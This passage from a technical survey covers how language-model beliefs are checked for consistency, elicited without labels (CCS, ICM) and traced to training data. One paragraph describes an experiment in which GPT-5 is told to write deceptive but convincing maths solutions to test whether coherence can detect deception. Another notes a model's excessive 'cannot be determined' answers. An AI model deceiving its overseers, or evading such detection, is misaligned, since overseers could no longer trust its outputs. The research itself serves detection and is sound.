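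Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a rule needed to reach the right answer. For example, REFLEX chose "a lung" over "the liver" as the organ a human cannot survive losing, because the graph had no rule stating that people have two lungs. A missing rule creates no contradiction, so the solver has nothing to repair. In about another 30%, the model's confidence in a false belief was too high, or the graph had too little evidence against it. Bad rules, ambiguous wording and questions with several valid answers each accounted for about 10%.

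### What a reader can learn from the graph

Even when REFLEX is wrong, its graph helps a reader find the mistake. Someone who doubts the answer about river deltas can see that it depends on the claim that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water, and reject that claim. An explanation written alongside a model's answer is less useful for this, because the model may not believe the reasons it gives, or may believe them and still reject the conclusion, as it did with the puddle.

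Kassner and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the solver computes the answer from it. They make this claim only about the combined system, not about how the language model reasons internally. They also did not test whether the graphs help users. Each chain of reasons ends in a statement supported only by the model's own "yes", whereas a dependency record can end in a document or an observation.

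### One model supplies the beliefs, the rules and the weights

The model writes the reasons, judges whether they are true and whether they support the conclusion, and supplies the confidence behind most of the weights. The fixed constraints and the tuned settings come from outside the model. On the tuning questions, consistency was 96.1% with everything switched on. It fell to 93.8% without the rules that the model had written, and to 90.4% without the fixed constraint linking each statement to its negation.

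Asking the model to check its own rules helps if it is unlikely to make the same mistake twice, but some mistakes pass the check. Entailer generated the argument that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, breathing is a kind of movement, and therefore some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. If a model rates such a rule highly, the solver will reject other beliefs to keep it. A misconception that shapes several related beliefs is even harder to remove, because those beliefs support each other.

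*BeliefBank*, with its outside rules, gained 16.5 points of F1, while REFLEX gained almost no accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the models and questions differed and BeliefBank's rules had helped to create its answer key. Still, it is consistent with what Kassner and colleagues warned in 2021, that asking the model for the rules would save labour but might add noise.

Better weights solve only part of the problem. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), which describes an earlier method with a similar solver, calculates the weight of a belief $E$ from two questions, one about the statement and one about its negation:

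$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{true} \mid E) - p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{true} \mid E) + p(\text{true} \mid \neg E)}$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek" and 0.3 for the negation, the weight is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. If it gives both the same probability, the weight is zero, which corrects for a bias toward answering "true". But a false statement still gets a weight close to 1 if the model gives it a high probability and its negation a probability near zero.

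### Measuring contradictions in later models

Entailer was a fairly small model even in 2023, and later models contradict themselves less. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set of items, for example by date. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the arrows form a loop, so that A comes before B, B before C and C before A, the answers cannot all be true. The score estimates the fewest arrows that must be reversed to remove every loop, as a share of the possible reversals. Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large sets, so the estimate may be too high.

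For 20 books, films and similar works, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7%, or about seven reversals out of a possible 190. It scored 9.5% on figures from the distant past and 1.1% on recent figures. The much smaller Qwen2-7B scored 23%, 56% and 50% on the same three sets. All 12 models contradicted themselves on at least one task.

This score needs no answer key, but a low score is only weak evidence that the answers are true. A model that reversed the true order of all the items would score a perfect zero. Lin and colleagues give the example of a coherent imaginary world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They also took the true order of the US states, reversed some arrows at random and had a program find the most consistent order. When few arrows were wrong, the program recovered almost exactly the true order. Because the errors were random, though, they did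 not share a cause.

Other tests measure consistency and skill together. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 logic questions, each written in five versions using changes such as double negation. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but they got all five versions right for only 86.6% and 60.3% of the questions, respectively. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for reasoning, got all five right for 96.9%. Even a model that made independent errors on 1.1% of all versions would get at least one version wrong for about 5% of the questions.

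A model that gave the same wrong verdict on all five versions would also fail, even though it had not contradicted itself. This affects how to interpret GPT-5.4's results with more reasoning. On questions about "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and its share of fully correct sets fell from 92% to 20%. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. On nested negations, the share rose from 50% to 94%, and the overall share stayed at 86.6%.

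In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that skill would not affect the measurement. They then tested whether the model's belief stayed the same as the text continued. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but larger size alone did not. The same training also increased the number of logical failures, so a model can hold a belief more steadily while reasoning from it less well. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and surface consistency do not necessarily occur together.

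### Consistency as a goal

A solver can check more when the premises come from outside the model. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models the facts of a case, such as a meeting schedule, and several linked questions about it. For each question, the model had to mark a statement as entailed by the facts, contradicted by them or unknown. A solver then checked whether the answers and the facts could all be true together. If not, it identified a group of conflicting answers, and the model revised one or more of them.

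| Method, with DeepSeek-R1 | Correct answers | Sets of answers without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer per question | 80% | 56% |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% |
| Solver and repair | 85% | 94% |

Voting improved individual answers but left most of the contradictions, because it treats each question separately. The solver removed most of the contradictions, but 15% of the answers were still wrong. A wrong answer doesn't always cause a contradiction. For example, if the facts don't settle whether two meetings overlap, a model can wrongly answer that they must overlap without contradicting the facts.

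The answer "unknown" commits a model to nothing, so a model that always gave it would never contradict itself. Salla and colleagues checked for this in two models and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19%. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that reduces such answers by asking about both a statement and its negation. The method improved both models tested, mainly by recovering definite answers where they had abstained. The paper advises care with questions that really are open.

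Engineers can also train a model to be consistent instead of repairing its answers afterwards. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model trained with BeliefBank's rules and a small set of facts beat a method with an external solver on consistency and factual accuracy. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for much wider use of such training, because consistency is often easier to check than correctness. They warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it says little of use, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers. This safeguard is harder to apply when coherence supplies the training labels.

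## Finding true statements by coherence alone: two algorithms and their failures

REFLEX starts from a model's answers and repairs the contradictions among them. Two other algorithms take unlabeled statements and search for the most coherent way to divide them into true and false. If this worked reliably, it would help most where gold labels are unavailable, such as on questions that nobody can yet answer.

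### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the concern that a model may give a false answer even when its activations contain the true one. A model that learned by imitating people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learned from human ratings may make errors that the raters miss. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), therefore ignores what the model writes and trains a probe on its activations:

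1. Write each question as a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, when the difference of interest is that one text is true and the other false.
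4. Train a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true. The training uses no labels and only minimises a loss.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of $p^+$ and the "No" text $p^-$, the loss for that pair is

$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first part is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the second part penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. For example:

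| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency part | Confidence part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS answers a question by averaging $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. The average is 0.85 in the first row, which means "yes", and 0.15 in the last row, which means "no", but both rows have the same loss. Minimizing the loss can therefore divide the questions into two groups, but it doesn't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both assignments and kept the higher figure, which requires gold labels. They also describe a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using conjunctions of statements.

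Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as sorting film reviews and common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, they put questions with wrong answers at the start of each prompt. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that UnifiedQA's activations still contained correct answers that it no longer gave.

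### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet them. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the study of semantic entropy.)

Take, for example, whether a question has an even number of words. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and imagine a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss is

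$$\left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

because the first bracket cancels out and either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so this probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0 and the "No" text a probability of 1. It confidently denies that cats are mammals, with a perfect loss.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A linear probe could represent this one only if the model's activations encoded the word count in a suitable form. In practice, the probe that CCS finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions.

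They had Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, process film reviews, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that don't use consistency also found the inserted word: clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most.

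Next, they inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, but the probes still mostly predicted her opinion when the prompt repeated it several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed examples of Alice's answers about other texts but not her view of the text in question. In the examples, she identified the topic correctly unless the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the kind of wrong answer she would give. PCA and clustering remained accurate.

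A probe trained with labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The other probes may not have found anything like Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could predict her opinion just by detecting whether the "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, an engineer who trusted the low loss would have been wrong about the reviews.

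Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why CCS tends to find the most prominent feature. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B using one part of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where full CCS was 87 to 100% accurate, the confidence part alone gave 81 to 100%, and the consistency part alone only 60 to 70%. The consistency part is easy to satisfy along a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every text then gets a probability near 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence part favours directions with a lot of variation. Truth is often one of these directions, because the two texts in a contrast pair differ in little else, but an inserted opinion is often one too.

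They propose measuring consistency relative to the amount of variation, which turns the search into a standard problem with an exact solution. The result no longer depends on random starting values, and its accuracy is similar to that of CCS. However, this probably does not solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found, because an inserted opinion can also vary a great deal and be perfectly consistent.

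### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept that many features can pass a simple logical test. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), therefore adds the requirement that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labelled statements the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled statements}) - I$$

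Here $x_i$ is a statement, $y_i$ is its label ("true" or "false") and $I$ counts logical conflicts between labels. The sum is called mutual predictability, and the weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50. To calculate each probability, the program puts the other statements and their labels in a prompt and uses a pretrained model with no further training to label the remaining statement.

Suppose one statement says that lying is more harmless than honesty, another says that cheating on a test of a program is more harmless than writing correct code, and two more say the reverse of each. A statement and its reverse can't both be true. One set of labels marks honesty and correct code as more harmless. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. Another set marks honesty and cheating as more harmless, which is harder to see as a single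 idea. If the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.4, the score is about −183. Neither set contains a logical conflict, so the scores differ only because of mutual predictability.

Conflicts have little effect on the score. The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, which costs 2 points, about as much as a fall in one label's probability from 0.52 to 0.50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many conflicts in place, so the search also repairs them directly:

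1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the others. The search can return to statements that already have labels, so it can correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label conflicts with another one, try the combinations that remove the conflict and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by $d$, keep it with a probability of $e^{-d/T}$.

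The number $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls, a technique called simulated annealing. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 points has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and a 21% chance after 1,000 steps. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search escape from poor sets of labels. When the search ends, the engineer trains the model on the labels or uses them as examples in a prompt.

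Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels from people or answer keys. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the maths task and the 70-billion-parameter version for the others:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer to a misleading question true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
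| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca it did better than labels from a single annotator per example, which are less reliable than gold labels. People are bad at the blog task. Five annotators reached an estimated 60% accuracy, so their labels would have been a poor guide for training.

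Wen and colleagues also tried a faster version of ICM on a commercial model, using the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They used the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A third reward model, based on the larger Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. On average they did about equally well, but the one trained using ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. No person or answer key graded these replies, so the comparison could miss any bias that the Claude-based reward models share.

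Wen and colleagues also compared the two reward models on the RewardBench benchmark, and the one with human labels was more accurate on average. It scored 66% on two difficult parts of the benchmark where most of the other reward models were close to guessing.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" shows the limits of ICM with a task designed to make it fail. In each pair of generated poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. ICM identified the better poem no more often than chance. Mentioning the sun is a coherent standard, but so is any ordinary idea of a good poem, and nothing in the unlabelled data favoured the sun standard. ICM can find a concept only if the model already connects it with the wording of the task.

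### Which part of the method does the work?

In early 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler methods in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They measured how far each method closed the accuracy gap between an untrained model and one with gold labels. If the first is right 50% of the time and the second 70%, a method that reaches 65% closes three quarters of the gap.

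One method, showing the model a few examples with random labels, closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about which statements are true, so the examples must help by showing the model what the task looks like. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with gold labels. On GSM8K, random labels stopped helping at about 61%, while gold labels reached 68%.

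A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. When Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with a rule that removed logical conflicts, it closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompts and 91 to 99% with training. Bootstrapping does not optimise mutual predictability, although it may increase it indirectly. The result therefore casts some doubt on Wen and colleagues' claim that mutual predictability is the most important part of ICM. It also suggests that these datasets are too easy to show whether ICM's extra search is worthwhile.

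It also takes much more computation. The amount grows with the square of the number of statements, because checking each new label means recalculating the probabilities of all the existing ones. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the answer key, because it required answers to the same question to get the same predicted label whenever they had the same gold label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The suggested answers include London, Rome and Moscow, all with the gold label "false". If the model labels one of them false, the rule labels the other two false. ICM's 90.9% on this dataset therefore relied partly on gold labels, although the method is supposed to need none.

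Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing other results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. An engineer without gold labels would not know when to stop. (One of the original team had replicated the main findings independently, with different code and another model, so the published results were probably not an accident.)

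The comparison also changed when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Results with gold labels improved by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple methods usually did not improve or fell to between 50 and 55%. They did not test ICM at that size. They think training on this many gold labels teaches the model something new, whereas unsupervised labels can only bring out knowledge already in the model.

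### Three stress tests

Many of the same researchers then tested the methods under harder conditions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets are unrealistically favourable because no feature in them is more prominent than truth, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

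They tested CCS, PCA and, instead of ICM, bootstrapping, which takes less compute. They also tested a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. This approach is called easy-to-hard generalisation because the engineer hopes the probe will also work on the harder task.

#### Features more prominent than truth

For the first test, Canavan and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. They then gave one of the two, chosen at random, a feature that had nothing to do with correctness:

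| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that a professor got the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Changed by less than 2 points |

The most natural explanation is that the model represents a professor's opinion more prominently than punctuation or tense. This fits the earlier experiments with Alice, but here the same weakness affected methods other than CCS and PCA. An existing remedy, which groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, made no appreciable difference.

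Real data can contain such features without anyone adding them. On a set of political statements, Canavan and colleagues asked in the prompt whether each statement was factually correct. All but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. On a set of news comments, they asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. All the methods except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their sexual explicitness. So clear instructions were not enough to direct the methods to the right feature.

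#### Unbalanced training data

CCS and PCA both normalise by subtracting the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of the "No" texts from each "No" text. If half of the claims are correct, each average mixes true and false texts, so the difference between true and false remains after the subtraction. But if every claim is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. The difference between the averages then includes the difference between true and false, so subtracting them should remove what the probe is meant to detect.

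Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0 to 100%. With only correct solutions, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well or better, although by the same argument they should have failed. Nobody has explained this asymmetry. Someone using these methods on unlabelled data would not normally know the share of correct claims, so the failure is hard to guard against.

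#### Questions with no factual answer

The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political claims in between.

Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variance in the scores that came from the maths statements. This share would approach 100% if all the political claims got the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for both kinds of statement had the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but the maths share was below 60% for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method. If the average scores for the two kinds are equal, a share of 60% means that the standard deviation of the maths scores was only about 22% larger than that of the political ones. A probe trained with labels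 did much better, so the model's activations contained the distinction.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods failed in different ways. Some of the unsupervised methods learned to separate maths from politics, since this was the most obvious division in the data. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels were coherent, but the political questions had no factually correct answers. Each round of bootstrapping used the labels from the previous one, so an initial leaning could turn into a firm rule.

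#### Partial remedies

The researchers tried two ways to make the methods more robust. They combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. They also added labelled data from the easy task, using it either alongside the CCS loss to train a probe or to set each probe's weight.

Combining PCA directions and using easy labelled data each helped in some tests, but neither was reliable across them. Combining PCA directions was the only method that avoided labelling the political statements by political leaning, but it did not solve the problem on the news comments. Easy labelled data helped in a separate test on sequences of computer commands, where at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With the larger Llama, the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller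 Llama, the probe reached only 0.67.

Canavan and colleagues worry most that these methods will fail unnoticed. People want to use them on tasks without gold labels, where a method that has found the wrong feature produces labels that look as orderly as true ones. Their results show that high accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence about such tasks. The results don't show how large the drops would be for the full method on a current model, because the models date from 2024, the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and none of the methods trained the whole model on its own labels, as ICM can.

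### When coherence should track truth

In support of these methods, Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Those beliefs can also be consistent, so adding more consistency conditions would not necessarily rule them out.

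Wen and colleagues argue more practically that human labels are also unreliable, especially on tasks that people do badly, and that unsupervised labels should improve as models do. In their proposal, people would still write the principles that an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. Coherence would supply the labels after people had specified the concept. This is more defensible than expecting coherence to find truth unaided, but the political statements show that naming the concept in the prompt may not be enough.

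Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why the methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ as

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

where the probabilities come from a model that serves as the prior. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. Without its minus sign, it is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code based on the model. Coherent answers have a short description because each one helps to predict the rest.

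In their example, there is a 30% chance that someone has mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations, with mustard or another sauce on the burger and ketchup or another sauce on the fries. Mayonnaise is then the least likely choice for each food separately, at 30% against 35% for each alternative, but mayonnaise with both is the most likely pair. It takes 1.74 bits to describe, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the most probable answer to each question separately would miss this pair.

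In statistics, penalising long descriptions is a standard way to avoid overfitting, which is when a system fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. If a set of answers takes $B$ bits to describe and there are $N$ labelled examples, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The penalty also limits how far accuracy on new questions can differ from accuracy on the labelled ones. With 10,000 labelled examples and $\delta$ at 5%, answers that take 100 bits have a margin of about 10 percentage points, and answers that take 1,000 bits have one of about 32.

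Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best guarantee of this kind. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available in practice. The theorem gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy and requires an assumption they describe as strong. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in experiments.

The theory also depends on labelled examples, and its formula guarantees nothing when $N$ is zero. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining on a vast amount of text provides the supervision, but the step from labelled examples to coherence alone is a conjecture. If they are right, these methods use coherence to extend what the model learned from its training data, rather than getting truth from coherence alone.

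The theory predicts that coherence will be a good guide to truth where the model's prior is close to the source of the correct answers, and that accuracy can fall without limit on subjects that the training data barely covered. The result for the poems about the sun fits this prediction, because the "correct" answers came from a private preference that the model had no basis for predicting.

It also reveals a weakness in ICM. Coherence predicts each answer from the earlier ones, whereas ICM's mutual predictability uses all the others. In the sauce example, mayonnaise on the burger makes mayonnaise on the fries certain, and vice versa, so mutual predictability gives the pair a perfect score of zero. If the chance of having mayonnaise with both were 1% instead of 30%, the score would still be zero, but the pair's description would grow from 1.74 bits to 6.64. A set of beliefs that support only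 one another can therefore get a perfect score under mutual predictability, however improbable the whole set is. Coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it penalizes that improbability.

The experimental support is preliminary. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, sometimes instructing it to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it assessed each solution separately. When they measured how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. It is unclear whether this method would detect deception that arises without instructions, or deception by a model trained to evade it.

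In another test, Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, each time using its answers to other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and typically came about halfway through, so much of the gain later disappeared. Picking the best round afterwards slightly exaggerates the peak, but the decline resembles the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw with ICM. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early, which requires a way to measure accuracy.

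They also think it unlikely that their method might settle on a coherent but false conspiracy theory, because such a theory would contradict too much of the training data, though they leave open whether those data are enough to single out the truth. This defence is much weaker for falsehoods that the training data repeat, since the model can easily predict them. Shrivastava and colleagues doubt, for the same reason, that simple methods will extract superhuman knowledge from future models, as some consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. If engineers train a model on documents that present a false fact as true, as Slocum and colleagues did, coherence will probably favour the falsehood.

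## Tracing a trained model's beliefs to its training documents

A coherent set of false beliefs can pass a test of coherence, but a record of sources may still reveal where they came from. Knowledge Vault kept such a record, linking each fact to the pages its extractors had read. A trained language model has none. Each batch of training documents slightly changes billions of numbers in the model, and nothing in those numbers points back to a particular document. An engineer has to reconstruct the provenance afterwards, either by searching the training data for the model's own words or by estimating which documents made the model more likely to write them. (An AI agent that records its reasons as it reaches each conclusion avoids this problem.)

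### Searching for the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the largest of these models at the time, the data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find every run of words in the answer that also appears in the training data, and discard any run that is part of a longer match. A run cannot continue past the end of a sentence, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
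2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, using the user's question and the model's answer as search terms. BM25 favours documents that contain many of the terms, especially the rare ones.

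The program measures how distinctive a run of tokens is by multiplying the tokens' frequencies in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the text give 10⁻¹⁰, while three tokens that each occur once in 100,000 give 10⁻¹⁵. The shorter run takes priority because its product is lower. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest runs instead, the documents were less relevant.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would be far too slow, so OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a passage takes about 40 steps, much like finding a word in a dictionary. If the full passage is missing, the longest partial match is next to where it would have been. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant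 to the conversation.

A match shows that the training data contain those words. For example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found pages with the same wording. The user can then open the original page and decide whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer or even supports it. For instance, the claim "the pharmacy on Mill Street opens on Sundays" would match a page that reads "Many people think the pharmacy on Mill Street opens on Sundays, but it stopped in March," even though the page contradicts the claim.

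Derived beliefs are even harder to trace this way. If a model worked out the pharmacy's opening hours by combining one page about who owns it with another about the chain's hours, the conclusion may not appear in any document. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found something similar when it applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision, though the decision is also much shorter.

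Small changes in wording can hide a source too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions, where each new name interrupts a match. The test used mean reciprocal rank, which gives a search 1 point if the true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages the points. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on snippets of more than 15 tokens.

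### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence methods estimate how the model would differ if a document had not been in the training data. Retraining the model without the document would show how its loss on a statement changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the statement, so a higher loss means a lower probability. Retraining for every document would take billions of training runs.

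An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate the result. It relies on the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Let $g_z$ and $g_q$ be the gradients for document $z$ and statement $q$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the documents should cancel out. If document $z$ then gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the parameters must shift until they cancel again, and this shift is approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1} g_z$. The loss on the statement changes by $g_q^{\top}$ times the shift. Removing one of $n$ documents is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so

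$$\text{rise in loss on } q \text{ without } z \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

A positive value means the document supported the statement. Suppose a model has two parameters, the document's gradient is (3, −1), the statement's is (2, 1), and the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 4 for the second. The product is 2 × 3 / 1 + 1 × (−1) / 4 = 5.75. If there are 1,000 documents, removing this one raises the statement's loss by 0.00575, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 49.7%. The second parameter contributes little, partly because its curvature is higher, meaning the rest of the training data constrain it more.

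The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with large networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, add that the effect of removing one document depends on random details of training and can fail to show the effect of removing a group. If 50 pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the model would not have learned the fact if all 50 were missing.

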